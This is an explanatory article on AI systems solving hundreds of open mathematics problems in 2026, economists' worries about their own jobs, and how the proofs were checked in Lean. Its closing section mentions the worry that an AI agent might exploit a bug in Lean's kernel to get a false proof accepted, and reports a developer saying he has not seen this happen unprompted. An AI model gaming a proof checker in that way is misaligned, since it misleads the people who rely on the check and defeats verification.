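# AI's solution of hundreds of open mathematics problems, and what economists fear for their own field

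## The reports of November 2026 and the work they concern

During 2026 artificial intelligence (AI) models began to solve open problems in mathematics, which are precisely stated questions that no one has yet answered. The largest batch came from OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, which published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems on 6 October (the October release). Marketplace's *What it means when AI helps solve complex math problems* (2026), a radio report of 2 November, described "something of an existential crisis" among mathematicians, though its guest, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, called the results a gift. By then economists were asking in public whether their own profession would be next. Economics borrows heavily from mathematics, and economists spend much of their working day on tasks that AI already does well, such as writing code, handling data and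 drafting text.

### Two reports that disagree

The Financial Times gathered testimony that AI was already reducing the need for economists, but Bloomberg Economics, the research arm of the news company Bloomberg, judged economists safer than mathematicians, at least for now.

*Ekonomerna räknade på AI:s påverkan* (Stenlund, 2026) summarised the Financial Times article in the Swedish business paper Realtid on 6 December. The main source is Jason Furman, a Harvard professor who chaired Barack Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, a White House staff of about 35. Furman thinks about ten people with today's AI could do much of what the 35 did. Jonathan Portes of King's College London once hired a part-time researcher to help study how Britain's post-Brexit migration rules had affected the labour market. This year he updated the study in a few weeks with AI. Michael Saunders of Oxford Economics,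 a forecasting firm, pointed out that economics teams in finance and central banking had already shrunk over several decades, and AI may shrink them further. Wendy Carlin of University College London expects cooperation, communication and critical thinking to become more valuable as AI takes over routine analysis. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania think private demand for new economics PhDs could halve.

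This evidence is limited and mixed. Portes described something that had happened in one project. Furman estimated what a smaller staff could do, Saunders extended an old trend, and the Pennsylvania researchers made a forecast. Stenlund's summary includes no count of economists who have lost work.

The Bloomberg Economics essay takes the opposite view. According to 凤凰网's *AI抢走了数学家的快乐，经济学家却松了口气* (2026), an account of 25 November on the Chinese news portal Ifeng, the essay argues that AI has taken the most enjoyable part of a mathematician's work. In pure mathematics, AI went straight to the hardest problems, although people usually expect it to remove the drudgery and leave the interesting problems to humans. The essay suggests that this could change who employs mathematicians and who wants to become one. It mentions that Dartmouth College has suspended admissions to its mathematics doctorate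 for 2027–28, although the college gave a departmental review as the reason. The essay concludes that economists who left mathematics for economics moved at the right time, mainly because mathematics is a closed system of deduction, whereas an economic forecast can change what it forecasts.

They support the case with reasoning and some history, noting that Adam Smith taught moral philosophy, John Maynard Keynes worked on probability, and Milton Friedman, as a student, wanted to be a mathematician. In Ifeng's account, they cite no test of AI on an economic task and no figures on hiring. So neither report settles much by itself. The two reports are also partly about different people. The Financial Times's witnesses were thinking mostly of junior staff and their routine analysis, while the Bloomberg writers had in mind professional forecasters. Both reports could be right, because a profession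 could lose much of its entry-level work and still keep its senior forecasters.

### Earlier signs of unease

Economists had voiced their unease before either article appeared. On 23 October, Irwin (2026) wrote in *AI economic research is getting really good*, on the news site Axios, that AI tools could now do much of the profession's work and that this raised "unnerving" questions. Furman told him that every conversation with colleagues at Harvard or in Washington was "some combination of excitement, angst and confusion". Furman had built Econvitals, a website of economic data and analysis, in his spare time, largely with Anthropic's AI model Claude.

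The economist and blogger Tyler Cowen (2026) had written in a similar mood on 12 September, in *The mathematicians rebel against AI*. He imagined a near future in which fewer economists carry the discipline's basic ways of thinking in their heads, because anyone can easily get the right answer from an AI. He found this "disturbing", partly because so much of his own standing rests on those ways of thinking, but he also expected enormous benefits to economic science.

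Other accounts were calmer. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), a news report of 3 November, presents Furman's team of ten as an assessment of what AI can do, not as a staffing proposal. It also cites an October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, which found no clear link between AI use and employment, but which covered the general workforce rather than economists in particular. A commentary from RIETI, a Japanese research institute, describes AI replacing a meaningful share of researchers as one of the more radical possibilities for the profession, and adds that economists do not currently seem to expect it.

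Only some of these people were reacting to mathematics. Cowen was responding to an open letter from 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in the subject. Another economist, Gans (2026), noted in *The Mathematicians are struggling* that the same letter came in what should have been one of the most exciting weeks in mathematics, and that the signatories were worried about how AI had come to solve a famous problem. The day after the October release, Gans (2026) wrote in *OpenAI drops a bomb on maths* that mathematicians were the first significant group to feel the disruption, and that nearly every knowledge worker would probably face it "over the next year or so". Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), who calls himself an unabashed optimist, also began with the crisis in mathematics in *Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists?*, a lecture at Emory University, and joked that economists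 now had a chance to get a head start on their own crisis.

Furman, by contrast, argued from the website he had built and from his years at the CEA, and Irwin does not report him mentioning theorems. Economists' unease therefore has at least two sources. One is an inference from what happened to mathematicians. The other, which does not depend on AI's success in mathematics, is economists' own experience of giving their work to AI.

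### The events in mathematics

In 2024 AI reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for gifted school pupils, and in 2025 it reached gold. In May 2026 OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In September it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The October release followed on the 6th. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Pagel (2026) explains in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that the Navier–Stokes and Riemann problems are two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars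 in 2000. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven before 2026.

### Open problems, proofs and AI agents

Unlike most hard questions, an open problem in mathematics is worded so exactly that mathematicians agree in advance on what would count as an answer. They would accept either a proof or a disproof. A proof is a chain of steps that starts from accepted assumptions and ends at the statement in question, with each step following logically from what came before.

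Euclid's argument that there are infinitely many primes is a standard example of a proof. (A prime is a whole number above one that only one and itself divide evenly.) Multiplying together all the primes in a finite list and adding one gives a number that leaves a remainder of one when divided by any of them. None of the listed primes divides this number, but every whole number above one has at least one prime factor, so the list must have missed a prime. The same reasoning applies to every finite list, so a few lines cover infinitely many cases. A disproof can be even shorter, because one counterexample refutes a claim about all cases. As djbinder (2026) writes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, "once a theorem is proven it stays proven". A computer can check every step of a proof if someone writes it in a language such as Lean.

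An AI agent is an AI model that works through a long task in many steps, using tools such as code and search, whereas a chatbot in its simplest use gives one reply to one question. An agent might write a short program, run it, read the error message, fix the fault and run it again before deciding what to do next. Economists already use agents. Scott Wallsten (2026) used them for a study that would have needed human research assistants a few years ago. For *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*, he had Claude read the acknowledgments of 11,718 working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, and record whether each one thanked a human for research assistance. ChatGPT then independently repeated the study to see whether the results held.

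### What economists do

Economists' work falls roughly into four kinds, though many people do more than one.

Economic theory is the branch of economics closest to mathematics. A theorist states assumptions about how people or firms behave and proves what follows from them. John Nash, for instance, proved that every game with a finite number of players and moves has at least one equilibrium if players may choose their moves at random. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The theorem is certain, but no proof can show whether a given market resembles the game. The Bloomberg writers end with Nash, a successful mathematician whose Nobel prize was in economics.

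Empirical economists use data to estimate facts and causes. In Portes's subject, for example, anyone can look up how many people worked in British restaurants after the migration rules changed, but no one can observe how many would have worked there had the rules stayed the same. A researcher must find a substitute for that missing case, perhaps an industry that never relied much on European workers, and then argue that nothing but the rule change explains the difference between the two. Economists use the term identification for this argument that an estimate measures a cause and not just a correlation. It requires knowledge of the setting as well as statistics, and other economists can reasonably reject it even when every calculation is right.

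Policy advisers bring economics to people who have to make decisions. The CEA has done this for presidents since 1946. Jason Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, compares it to an in-house think tank. While he chaired it, from mid-2013 to the start of 2017, its staff wrote dozens of public reports, on subjects from competition between firms to the employment of men, and worked on policies including Medicare payments and criminal justice. The advice has to suit its reader. Jared Bernstein, who chaired the council under President Biden, said that White House officials want to know how markets will react to a new jobs report, but want even more to know how it fits the administration's agenda and the president's trip to Iowa that day (Irwin 2026, *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance*).

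In a Bloomberg column, Claudia Sahm, a former economist at the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) who also worked under Furman at the CEA, recalled trying to answer a question from the president. 凤凰网's *用AI换掉20个经济学家”，奥巴马前顾问引爆论战* (2026), a second Ifeng account, retells the story. A magazine writer had admitted to being among the nearly half of Americans who could not find $400 in an emergency without borrowing or selling something. The president wanted to know why so many people were still in that position in the seventh year of an economic recovery. Sahm and her colleagues searched every dataset they could find, wrote several memos and went back to the president and his senior staff more than once. Sahm wrote that AI would have made the data work faster but could not have written a better answer, because nobody had one at the time.

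Forecasting means estimating where growth, prices, employment or interest rates will go. Governments need forecasts for their budgets, and banks and consultancies produce them for clients. Much of the work is steady monitoring. Irwin cites "Fed watchers", who read Federal Reserve officials' speeches and judge how far each one leans towards higher or lower interest rates. Events eventually show whether a forecast was right, but one correct forecast may be luck, and it can take years to tell whether a forecaster is skilled.

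### Who does the junior work, and what they learn from it

All four kinds of work depend to some degree on junior people, empirical research most of all. Wallsten calls research assistants the "junior partners" of empirical research. They clean the data, write the code and run the first estimates, and in return they get training, modest pay, a letter of recommendation and sometimes a line in the acknowledgments. The CEA also relies on junior people. Of its 35 or so staff, about ten are senior economists, many of them professors on leave, and about ten are juniors, often about to start a PhD or partway through one.

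Furman had such a junior job himself under President Clinton. He tracked economic data and wrote short memos on it, drafted reports, helped with the administration's forecast, and worked on speeches for the council's chairs, Joseph Stiglitz and then Janet Yellen. He now believes AI, directed by senior people, could easily do 95 percent of that job, but he also writes that he would not be the person he is today without having done it.

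Sahm's career followed a similar path. She remembered the $400 question, and some years later she ran the Federal Reserve survey that contains it. Her best-known work, the Sahm rule, grew out of her time at the CEA and the Federal Reserve during the deep recession that began in 2007. The rule signals a recession when the three-month average of the unemployment rate is at least half a percentage point above its low of the previous twelve months. She has pointed out that Furman's former staff went on to found the Yale Budget Lab and to run economic policy at the US Treasury.

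This is why a threat to junior work worries people whose own positions are secure. According to *Бывший экономист Белого дома Фурман предрек замену экономистов на ИИ* (2026), the Russian agency ПРАЙМ's summary of a Bloomberg report, Furman thinks the greatest danger may be the loss not only of jobs but also of the process by which people learn the jobs that remain. Employers who can get the analysis from a machine have less reason to hire and train beginners. The fear is plausible, but the evidence so far is largely the recollections of people for whom the apprenticeship worked. It is unclear from their accounts how much they learned from the routine tasks and how much from sitting near Stiglitz and Yellen. If they learned mostly from being near senior economists, a different kind of first job might teach just as well.

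### The question for the evidence

Goldsmith-Pinkham divides knowledge work into production, verification and judgement. Production is making something, such as a proof, a dataset or a memo. Verification is checking whether it is correct. Judgement, broadly, is deciding which question to ask and whether the answer is the one that was needed. In the mathematics of 2026, AI did the production under favourable conditions, because mathematicians had already posed the questions and others can check a finished proof line by line. An economic theorist often works under similar conditions, but they hold only partly for someone estimating the effect of a migration rule or explaining to a president why so many people lack $400. It is therefore unclear whether success at proof predicts success at economics.

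## How many problems were solved, and which

The October release alone justifies the word "hundreds", but the exact figure depends on what one counts. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts and sorted them into 372 groups, one for each problem, so counting manuscripts nearly doubles the total. Häggström (2026) counted manuscripts in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* and wrote that each one solved an important open problem. More than a third of the 372 results are partial.

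### How OpenAI produced the release

The results came from a model that the public cannot use. OpenAI's 6 October announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, describes it only as an internal frontier model, meaning one of the company's most capable systems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) treats it as the same model OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem a month earlier. The company ran 10,000 agents together for 88 hours on that problem and spent millions of dollars on computing. It used a single agent and a single prompt for almost all of the October results, according to a Scientific American report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

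On average, each result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the premium version of the company's chatbot. In *On mass-produced math* (10 October), Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate that this amounts to 1 million to 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and costs $100 to $1,000. They stress that both ranges are very rough.

That average covers only the successful attempts. OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems, and if every attempt cost as much as a successful one, the total was between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per published result. Failed attempts may have cost more or less than successful ones, depending on how soon OpenAI stopped them. Even $11,000 is no more than a university pays a mathematician for a few months.

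Outsiders cannot repeat the exercise because they do not have the model. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results, along with a summary of the model's reasoning on each. A prompt can be a bare question or a page of hints, so it is hard to say how much help the agent had at the start on the other 362 results.

### Full solutions and partial ones

Leech and colleagues break down the problems OpenAI claims to have solved. The last two columns below are calculated from their percentages and the figure of 4,000 attempts.

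| Kind of result | Share of the 372 results | Number of results | Share of the 4,000 problems tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem fully solved | 63% | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Special cases solved | 27% | about 100 | 2.5% |
| Other progress | 10% | about 37 | 0.9% |
| All results | 100% | 372 | 9.3% |

The totals come from OpenAI. TechSpot reports the same totals, and The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) also attributes the figure of 4,000 to the company. The split between full and partial solutions is less certain because it comes from Leech and colleagues' account and does not appear in OpenAI's announcement. The split was also provisional, since OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs by 10 October.

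A result can be both a full solution to one problem and a special case of another. One of the October results settles the Kakeya conjecture in four dimensions. The conjecture is that any set containing a line segment in every direction must have the full dimension of the space around it, even though such a set can have zero volume. Mathematicians had already proved this in two and three dimensions. The October proof fully answers the four-dimensional question, but it is a special case of the general conjecture, which covers every dimension.

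Leech and colleagues also counted 78 counterexamples, or 21% of the results. The rest were mostly general arguments. A computer can sometimes find a counterexample by testing many candidates, but testing cases one by one cannot prove a claim about infinitely many of them. Two months earlier, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) had sorted AI's successes into two kinds: counterexamples, and new applications of known techniques that experts had overlooked. The October figures make it harder to attribute AI's successes to counterexamples, but they do not show how many of the general arguments used known techniques. Scientific American expected mathematicians to need months to find out.

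### Why the success rate fell from 45% to 9%

Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%. At that rate, 4,000 attempts would have produced 1,800 results, almost five times as many as the company published in October. A success rate depends on the list of problems as much as on the model, so the difference does not show that the model had become worse.

The share of problems a model solves can depend heavily on which problems are on the list. Suppose a model solves half of the problems that few people have seriously tried, but only one in a hundred of the famous ones. It would solve about 45% of a list of 90 neglected problems and 10 famous ones. The same model would solve about 9.3% of a list of 17 neglected problems and 83 famous ones.

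On 1 August OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In late summer theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, passed on a rumour that the company had tried about 500 problems to get them, which would be an even lower success rate of 2%. The rumour may be false, and even if it is true, 2% may be too low, because OpenAI called the ten a selection and might have held back other successes.

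These three percentages are therefore a poor measure of how fast AI improved between August and October. A fair comparison would give successive models the same problems, with some measure of how hard each problem is. The research group Epoch AI has built a set of open problems partly for this purpose. In *FrontierMath*, Epoch AI asks whether the problems AI solved earlier were significant and how hard people had tried to solve them. A percentage is hard to interpret without answers to both questions.

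The October rate does help in judging what such a model could do for economists. OpenAI could publish its 372 results and set aside the more than 3,600 problems on which the model had made no publishable progress, but an adviser whom the president has asked about the $400 emergency cannot switch to a question that the model answers well.

### The zeros of the zeta function

The most celebrated October result concerns the Riemann zeta function. For any number *s* greater than one, the function is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + ... Leonhard Euler showed in the eighteenth century that this sum equals a product with one factor for each prime number. Bernhard Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part and correspond to points on a plane.

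At some of these points the function equals zero. Apart from one family that mathematicians understand completely, all of these zeros lie in a vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. Their positions determine how the primes are spaced. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) compares the zeros to musical notes that, played together, give the locations of the primes. The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that every zero in the strip lies on its centre line, where the real part is exactly 1/2. Computers have checked trillions of zeros and found all of them on the line, but there are infinitely many, and a single one off the line would refute the hypothesis.

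Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin region at the edge of the strip, and that region narrows higher up the plane. In a 199-page manuscript, OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Because the zeros lie symmetrically about the centre line, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so the result rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip.

The result implies that the number of primes below *x* differs from the standard estimate by at most about *x*^(7/8), ignoring slower-growing factors. For example, there are roughly 10^38 primes below 10^40, and the error is at most around 10^35, or a thousandth of the total. The full Riemann hypothesis implies a limit of around 10^20.

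Rutgers mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that a human author would have earned "an instant Fields Medal" for the proof. Leech and colleagues quote another mathematician, Calegari, who called it an intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without the full hypothesis. Leech and colleagues themselves were less sure of its originality. The proof includes a new sieve, a technique for counting primes by filtering out other numbers, but according to the manuscript, its main contribution is making two existing methods work together. They also saw no practical use for the result. It removes chance from some computer algorithms, but the versions that rely on chance are already fast.

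The record lasted 45 days, until Alpöge's proof of the full hypothesis. According to Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that proof also applies to the Dirichlet L-functions. These relatives of the zeta function describe narrower families of primes, such as those that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The October manuscript had covered these functions only up to the same 7/8 limit.

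### Equations with solutions in fractions

In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a procedure to decide whether any given equation built from whole numbers, unknowns, additions and multiplications has a solution in whole numbers. This was the tenth problem on his list for the new century. The equation *y*² = *x*³ − 2, for instance, has the solution *x* = 3, *y* = 5. Trying every set of values in turn will eventually find a solution if there is one, but the search will never stop if there isn't. In 1970 mathematicians completed a proof that no procedure can give the right answer for every equation.

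That left open the same question about fractions. It is a separate question because an equation such as 2*x* = 1 can have a solution in fractions but none in whole numbers. Mathematicians hoped to extend the 1970 answer to fractions with a filter, a set of equations that have a solution in fractions exactly when a given number is whole. Adding the filter to any equation would have turned a question about whole numbers into one about fractions. A procedure for fractions would then have worked for whole numbers too, which the 1970 answer rules out, so there could be no procedure for fractions either.

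Nobody could find the filter, but the model's 62-page proof reaches the negative answer without one. The proof depends on two other new results from the October release, which Leech and colleagues described as unconfirmed on 10 October. An error in either would leave a gap in the proof. Four other manuscripts similarly rely on the zeta result, so the 372 results can't be counted as 372 independent successes.

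### The other results of 2026

AI's first successes with open problems were mostly on questions posed by Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century Hungarian mathematician who left behind thousands of them. As late as August 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* traced AI's greatest successes in mathematics to these questions. One of them, the unit distance conjecture, held that the number of pairs of points one unit apart can grow only barely faster than the number of points. OpenAI's model found a way to place the points that produces more such pairs than the conjecture allows.

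By the summer, the solved problems covered a wider range. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge lists late-July announcements that two more conjectures, one 30 years old and the other 153, were false. The ten results of 1 August followed. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Astra Solved Decades-Old Math Problems For $2,000*, each problem had been open for at least a decade, and only three came from Erdős. One of the others concerned how densely balls of equal size can fill a space of many dimensions. The model lowered the general upper limit on that density, which nobody had improved since 1978.

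In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes prize problem, which asks whether a fluid flow in three dimensions that starts out smooth must stay smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite at some point. Unlike most of the results in the October release, this one came from OpenAI picking a single famous problem and spending heavily on it.

The results came closer together in late November. On 23 November, three days after the Riemann proof, Anthropic released a proof that two classes of calculation, which computer scientists call VP and VNP, are different. OpenAI released its own proof hours later. The question is whether certain formulas that are short to define can be impossible to calculate quickly. Since the late 1970s, computer scientists had treated it as a warm-up for P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve. Herbst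 writes that Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, was hosting a dinner on the evening of 24 November when a guest noticed another OpenAI result, on matrix multiplication.

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly in graphics, statistics and AI. With the method taught in schools, multiplying two matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns takes about *n*³ steps, so doubling *n* takes eight times as many steps. Researchers had brought the exponent down from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected the true minimum to be 2. OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. With the best possible method, doubling *n* therefore takes about 4.8 times as many steps for very large matrices. The proof combines a method that reaches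 9/4, which OpenAI had published in October, with an argument that no method can do better.

OpenAI's two optimisation results of the same day concern linear programming, a technique for finding the best plan when both the goal and the limits are simple sums. Economists know it as a way to allocate scarce resources. Sophie Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the two questions the field's big open problems. To answer one of them, OpenAI's model found an algorithm whose number of arithmetic steps depends only on how many unknowns and limits the plan has, not on how many digits the numbers have.

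The other question was geometric. The possible plans form a many-sided solid, and the best plan is at one of its corners. The simplex method, the classic way to solve these problems, moves along the edges from corner to corner. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that a reasonably short path always connects any two corners, and OpenAI's model disproved it. So on some solids the simplex method can need a very long path whichever edges it follows, and a method that is fast on every such problem has to do something other than follow edges.

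### Counts across the year

Mathematicians solve open problems every year without AI, so a long list of results does not show how unusual 2026 was. Damon Binder, the researcher who posts as djbinder, used a list of 300 leading problems to compare results with and without AI. According to his analysis, quoted in Techno | Phil | oSoph's blog post *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026), 95 of the 300 were solved that year. AI systems, or people working with them, solved 88, and people working alone solved the other seven.

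The blog also uses Binder's analysis to estimate that the last six months brought as much progress as about 25 years of ordinary research. This figure is extrapolated from the pace at which people used to solve such problems, and it changes a lot with the pace chosen. People working without AI solved seven of the problems in the first eleven months of 2026. At that rate, they would have needed about twelve years to solve the other 88. Seven is too few to support a firm estimate, and some of the people who solved problems with AI might have solved them without it. By either calculation, though, mathematics progressed many times faster than usual.

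Leech and colleagues cite a similar ranking, in which the October release appears to solve 90 of the 500 most important open problems. An AI made that ranking, so it is weak evidence of what mathematicians consider important.

A far larger count appeared at the end of November. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* described how volunteers had pointed their own AI agents at a public list of open problems on the website Left to Solve. *Left to Solve AI Math Claims Face Verification Concerns* (2026), a post on the blog Number 10, objected that many of the 2,616 accepted proofs still needed a ruling and that many others answered the wrong question.

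The site's list is also much broader than the others. On 2 December it contained 45,232 problems, and Left to Solve has since raised the total to 57,410. They range from the Millennium Prize Problems to conjectures in the OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences, where an entry may record a pattern that somebody noticed and nobody has tried very hard to prove. Adding the 2,616 to the 372 would give a remark about a number sequence the same weight as Hilbert's tenth problem. Binder's count of 88 is much smaller but more informative, because he focused on problems that stand out.

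### Breadth, difficulty and cost

The October release covers most of the main areas of mathematics, and a general-purpose agent produced nearly all of it without a separate system for each field. This breadth counts against the idea that AI was suited to only one kind of problem, which was still a reasonable view when most of the successes came from Erdős's collection.

Difficulty is harder to judge from a list that the solver has chosen. If OpenAI tries 4,000 problems and reports the ones it solved, the famous problems among them may be those that happened to be easier for AI than for people. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that people had for decades named it as the result that would signal dangerously advanced AI. A week before the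 proof, forecasters still didn't expect one until 2035. Anthropic had also published an earlier, unsuccessful attempt by Claude in August.

The Riemann proof, the hardest result of the year, is less useful as evidence of what AI can do alone. Häggström attributes it to "judicious and patient prompting" by Alpöge, a professional mathematician, which makes it a collaboration. Most of the October results needed one prompt, but they were generally less famous.

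Costs varied just as widely. A typical October result took a few hundred dollars' worth of computing, while Navier–Stokes took millions. The zeta result fell outside OpenAI's standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues assume it used far more than three hours. A research group with an ordinary budget could afford a typical October attempt, if it had access to the model, but not the Navier–Stokes effort.

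Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes AI's successes up to July as an existence proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematical research. A list of successes cannot show how likely AI is to solve the next problem, or what distinguishes the problems it solves from those it does not. The 3,600 or so failures would help to answer both questions.

The count also doesn't measure the value of the results. One October manuscript speeds up the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies and runs constantly in phones and medical scanners. The usual method takes a number of steps proportional to *n* log *n* for a signal of *n* measurements. The new one replaces log *n* with log *n* raised to the power 0.9999999999999. For a billion measurements, this shrinks the factor by less than one part in a billion. Theorists care because the result shows that the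 old formula was not the limit, but the difference is too small for engineers to notice. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, did not expect anyone to use the algorithm soon and knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results. He was sure that some of the ideas in them would prove useful once mathematicians understood them, unless people were content to leave the understanding to AI as well.

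## How the proofs were checked

Mathematicians normally check a new proof by having one or two specialists read it for a journal, which may take months for a long paper, and the specialists can still miss a mistake. Nobody could check 722 manuscripts that way in a few weeks, or is likely to read all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof. Much of the confidence in the 2026 results therefore rests on computer checks, mainly in Lean.

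### How Lean works

Lean is one of several languages for writing proofs that a computer can check. The mathematician Taylor (2026) writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that Lean's main attraction is Mathlib, a large library of formalised definitions and theorems that new proofs can build on.

An example on Lean's website proves a fact that Euclid's argument about primes depends on: every whole number above one has a prime factor. It starts with a definition. A number *n* is prime if it is greater than 1 and no number between 1 and *n* divides it. Next comes the formal statement, which takes one line:

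`∀ n, 1 < n → ∃ k, IsPrime k ∧ k ∣ n`

In words, for every *n* greater than 1 there is some *k* that is prime and divides *n*.

The proof has two cases. If *n* is prime, then *k* is *n* itself. If not, some smaller number above 1 divides *n*. Applying the same theorem to that smaller number gives a prime that divides it, and this prime also divides *n*. Short commands call automated tools that fill in the routine steps, so the author doesn't have to write them out.

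Lean then expands the proof into elementary steps and passes them to the kernel, a small program that contains the rules of logic. The kernel checks that each step follows by those rules from a definition, an earlier theorem or one of a few basic assumptions called axioms. If any step fails, it rejects the proof. A fault in the automated tools can't get a bad proof accepted, since the kernel checks whatever they produce. Authors can mark an unfinished part of a proof with the word `sorry`, but Lean records the gap as an extra axiom, so anyone who lists the axioms behind a theorem will see it.

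### What a person must still confirm

If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement follows from the definitions and axioms. A person still has to check that the statement and definitions mean what mathematicians intended.

Suppose the definition of a prime had left out "greater than 1". The number 1 would then count as prime, because no number between 1 and itself divides it. Since 1 divides every number, the theorem would be trivially true, with *k* equal to 1 every time. The kernel would accept the proof, and the line of code above would look the same, but the theorem would be useless for Euclid's argument.

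A similar slip can turn a true theorem into a false statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a 12 November post on the blog of Kevin Buzzard, a formalisation expert at Imperial College London, includes a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The real theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. The faulty version covers all of Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Lean's kernel would accept a one-line disproof of this version, but the disproof would have no bearing on the real theorem.

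An expert can spot that mistake at a glance, but some statements are far longer. Stating the Hodge conjecture, an unsolved Millennium Prize Problem, takes more than 10,000 lines of Lean on top of the Mathlib library, because Mathlib still lacks some of the concepts. A mistake in any of the definitions could change what the final line means.

### The October release

OpenAI published Lean proofs for many of its October results and promised more. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, records the warning in OpenAI's online repository notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

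On 10 October Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete Lean proof at 42%, but said no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By 12 November Xena had reported that some did not. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. If each of the 290 belongs to a different manuscript, the code states the main theorem for about 252 manuscripts, or 35% of the 722. Konstantin Kakaes's weekly Quanta Magazine column, *Transformation*, also put the share of results with formal proofs at about a third.

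One of the mismatches concerns Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960. The manuscript claims to prove it in full, but the Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. Buzzard calls even that an impressive achievement and points out that OpenAI never claimed the code covered the main theorem. He has the impression that the company published before finishing some of the formalisations. He had no reason to think the remaining results would fail the tests, but nobody had yet systematically tested many of them.

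OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error (a plus where there should have been a minus, or the reverse), according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved math problems* (2026). None of the three had Lean code, and Lean's kernel would have rejected a proof containing the same error.

Leech and colleagues also counted 14 other proofs that had needed repairs by 10 October, which they consider normal in advanced mathematics. Xena's post of 12 November still reported three withdrawals. If each repaired proof corresponds to one manuscript, the withdrawals and repairs together affected 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%. This is a minimum, because it includes only errors that somebody found and repairs from only the first four days.

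Human mathematicians make mistakes too. The start-up Axiom Math recently formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof spans tens of thousands of pages by many authors. Quanta Magazine reports that Axiom found 96 errors in 47 published papers in the process, all minor and correctable. This count isn't directly comparable with the one for the October manuscripts, because Axiom had to work through every step, while most readers of the manuscripts had only begun. But it does suggest that a few repairs don't indicate unusually careless work.

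### How one error spreads

Only one of the three withdrawn manuscripts contained the sign error. The other two used a construction from that manuscript, so they failed as well, even if their own arguments were all correct.

The risk grows with the number of papers a proof relies on. If every unchecked paper has a 3% chance of containing a fatal error, a paper that stands alone is 97% likely to be sound. One that relies on five others is sound only if all six are, which is about 83% likely if the errors are independent. A fatal error in an earlier paper leaves the later theorem unproved but not necessarily false, and repairing the earlier paper may restore all the proofs that depend on it.

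Formalisation makes this dependence visible, because anyone who formalises a later paper in Lean must either formalise the earlier results too or list them openly as assumptions. The four October manuscripts that rely on the zeta result have a firm base, since that result has a Lean proof and someone outside OpenAI has repeated the check. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function, which Leech and colleagues think leaves little room for rigging. As of 10 October, the solution to Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions had not yet been confirmed in this way.

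### Errors in the checker

The kernel is itself a program, and a bug in it could let a false proof through. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), writes that AI agents have become very good at finding such bugs. He published two reports on kernel bugs in August alone. Some people also worried that an agent told to prove something difficult might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof. In *Riemann con leche*, the Lean developer Breitner (2026) calls this worry theoretical. He has not yet seen an agent try it without being explicitly asked to.

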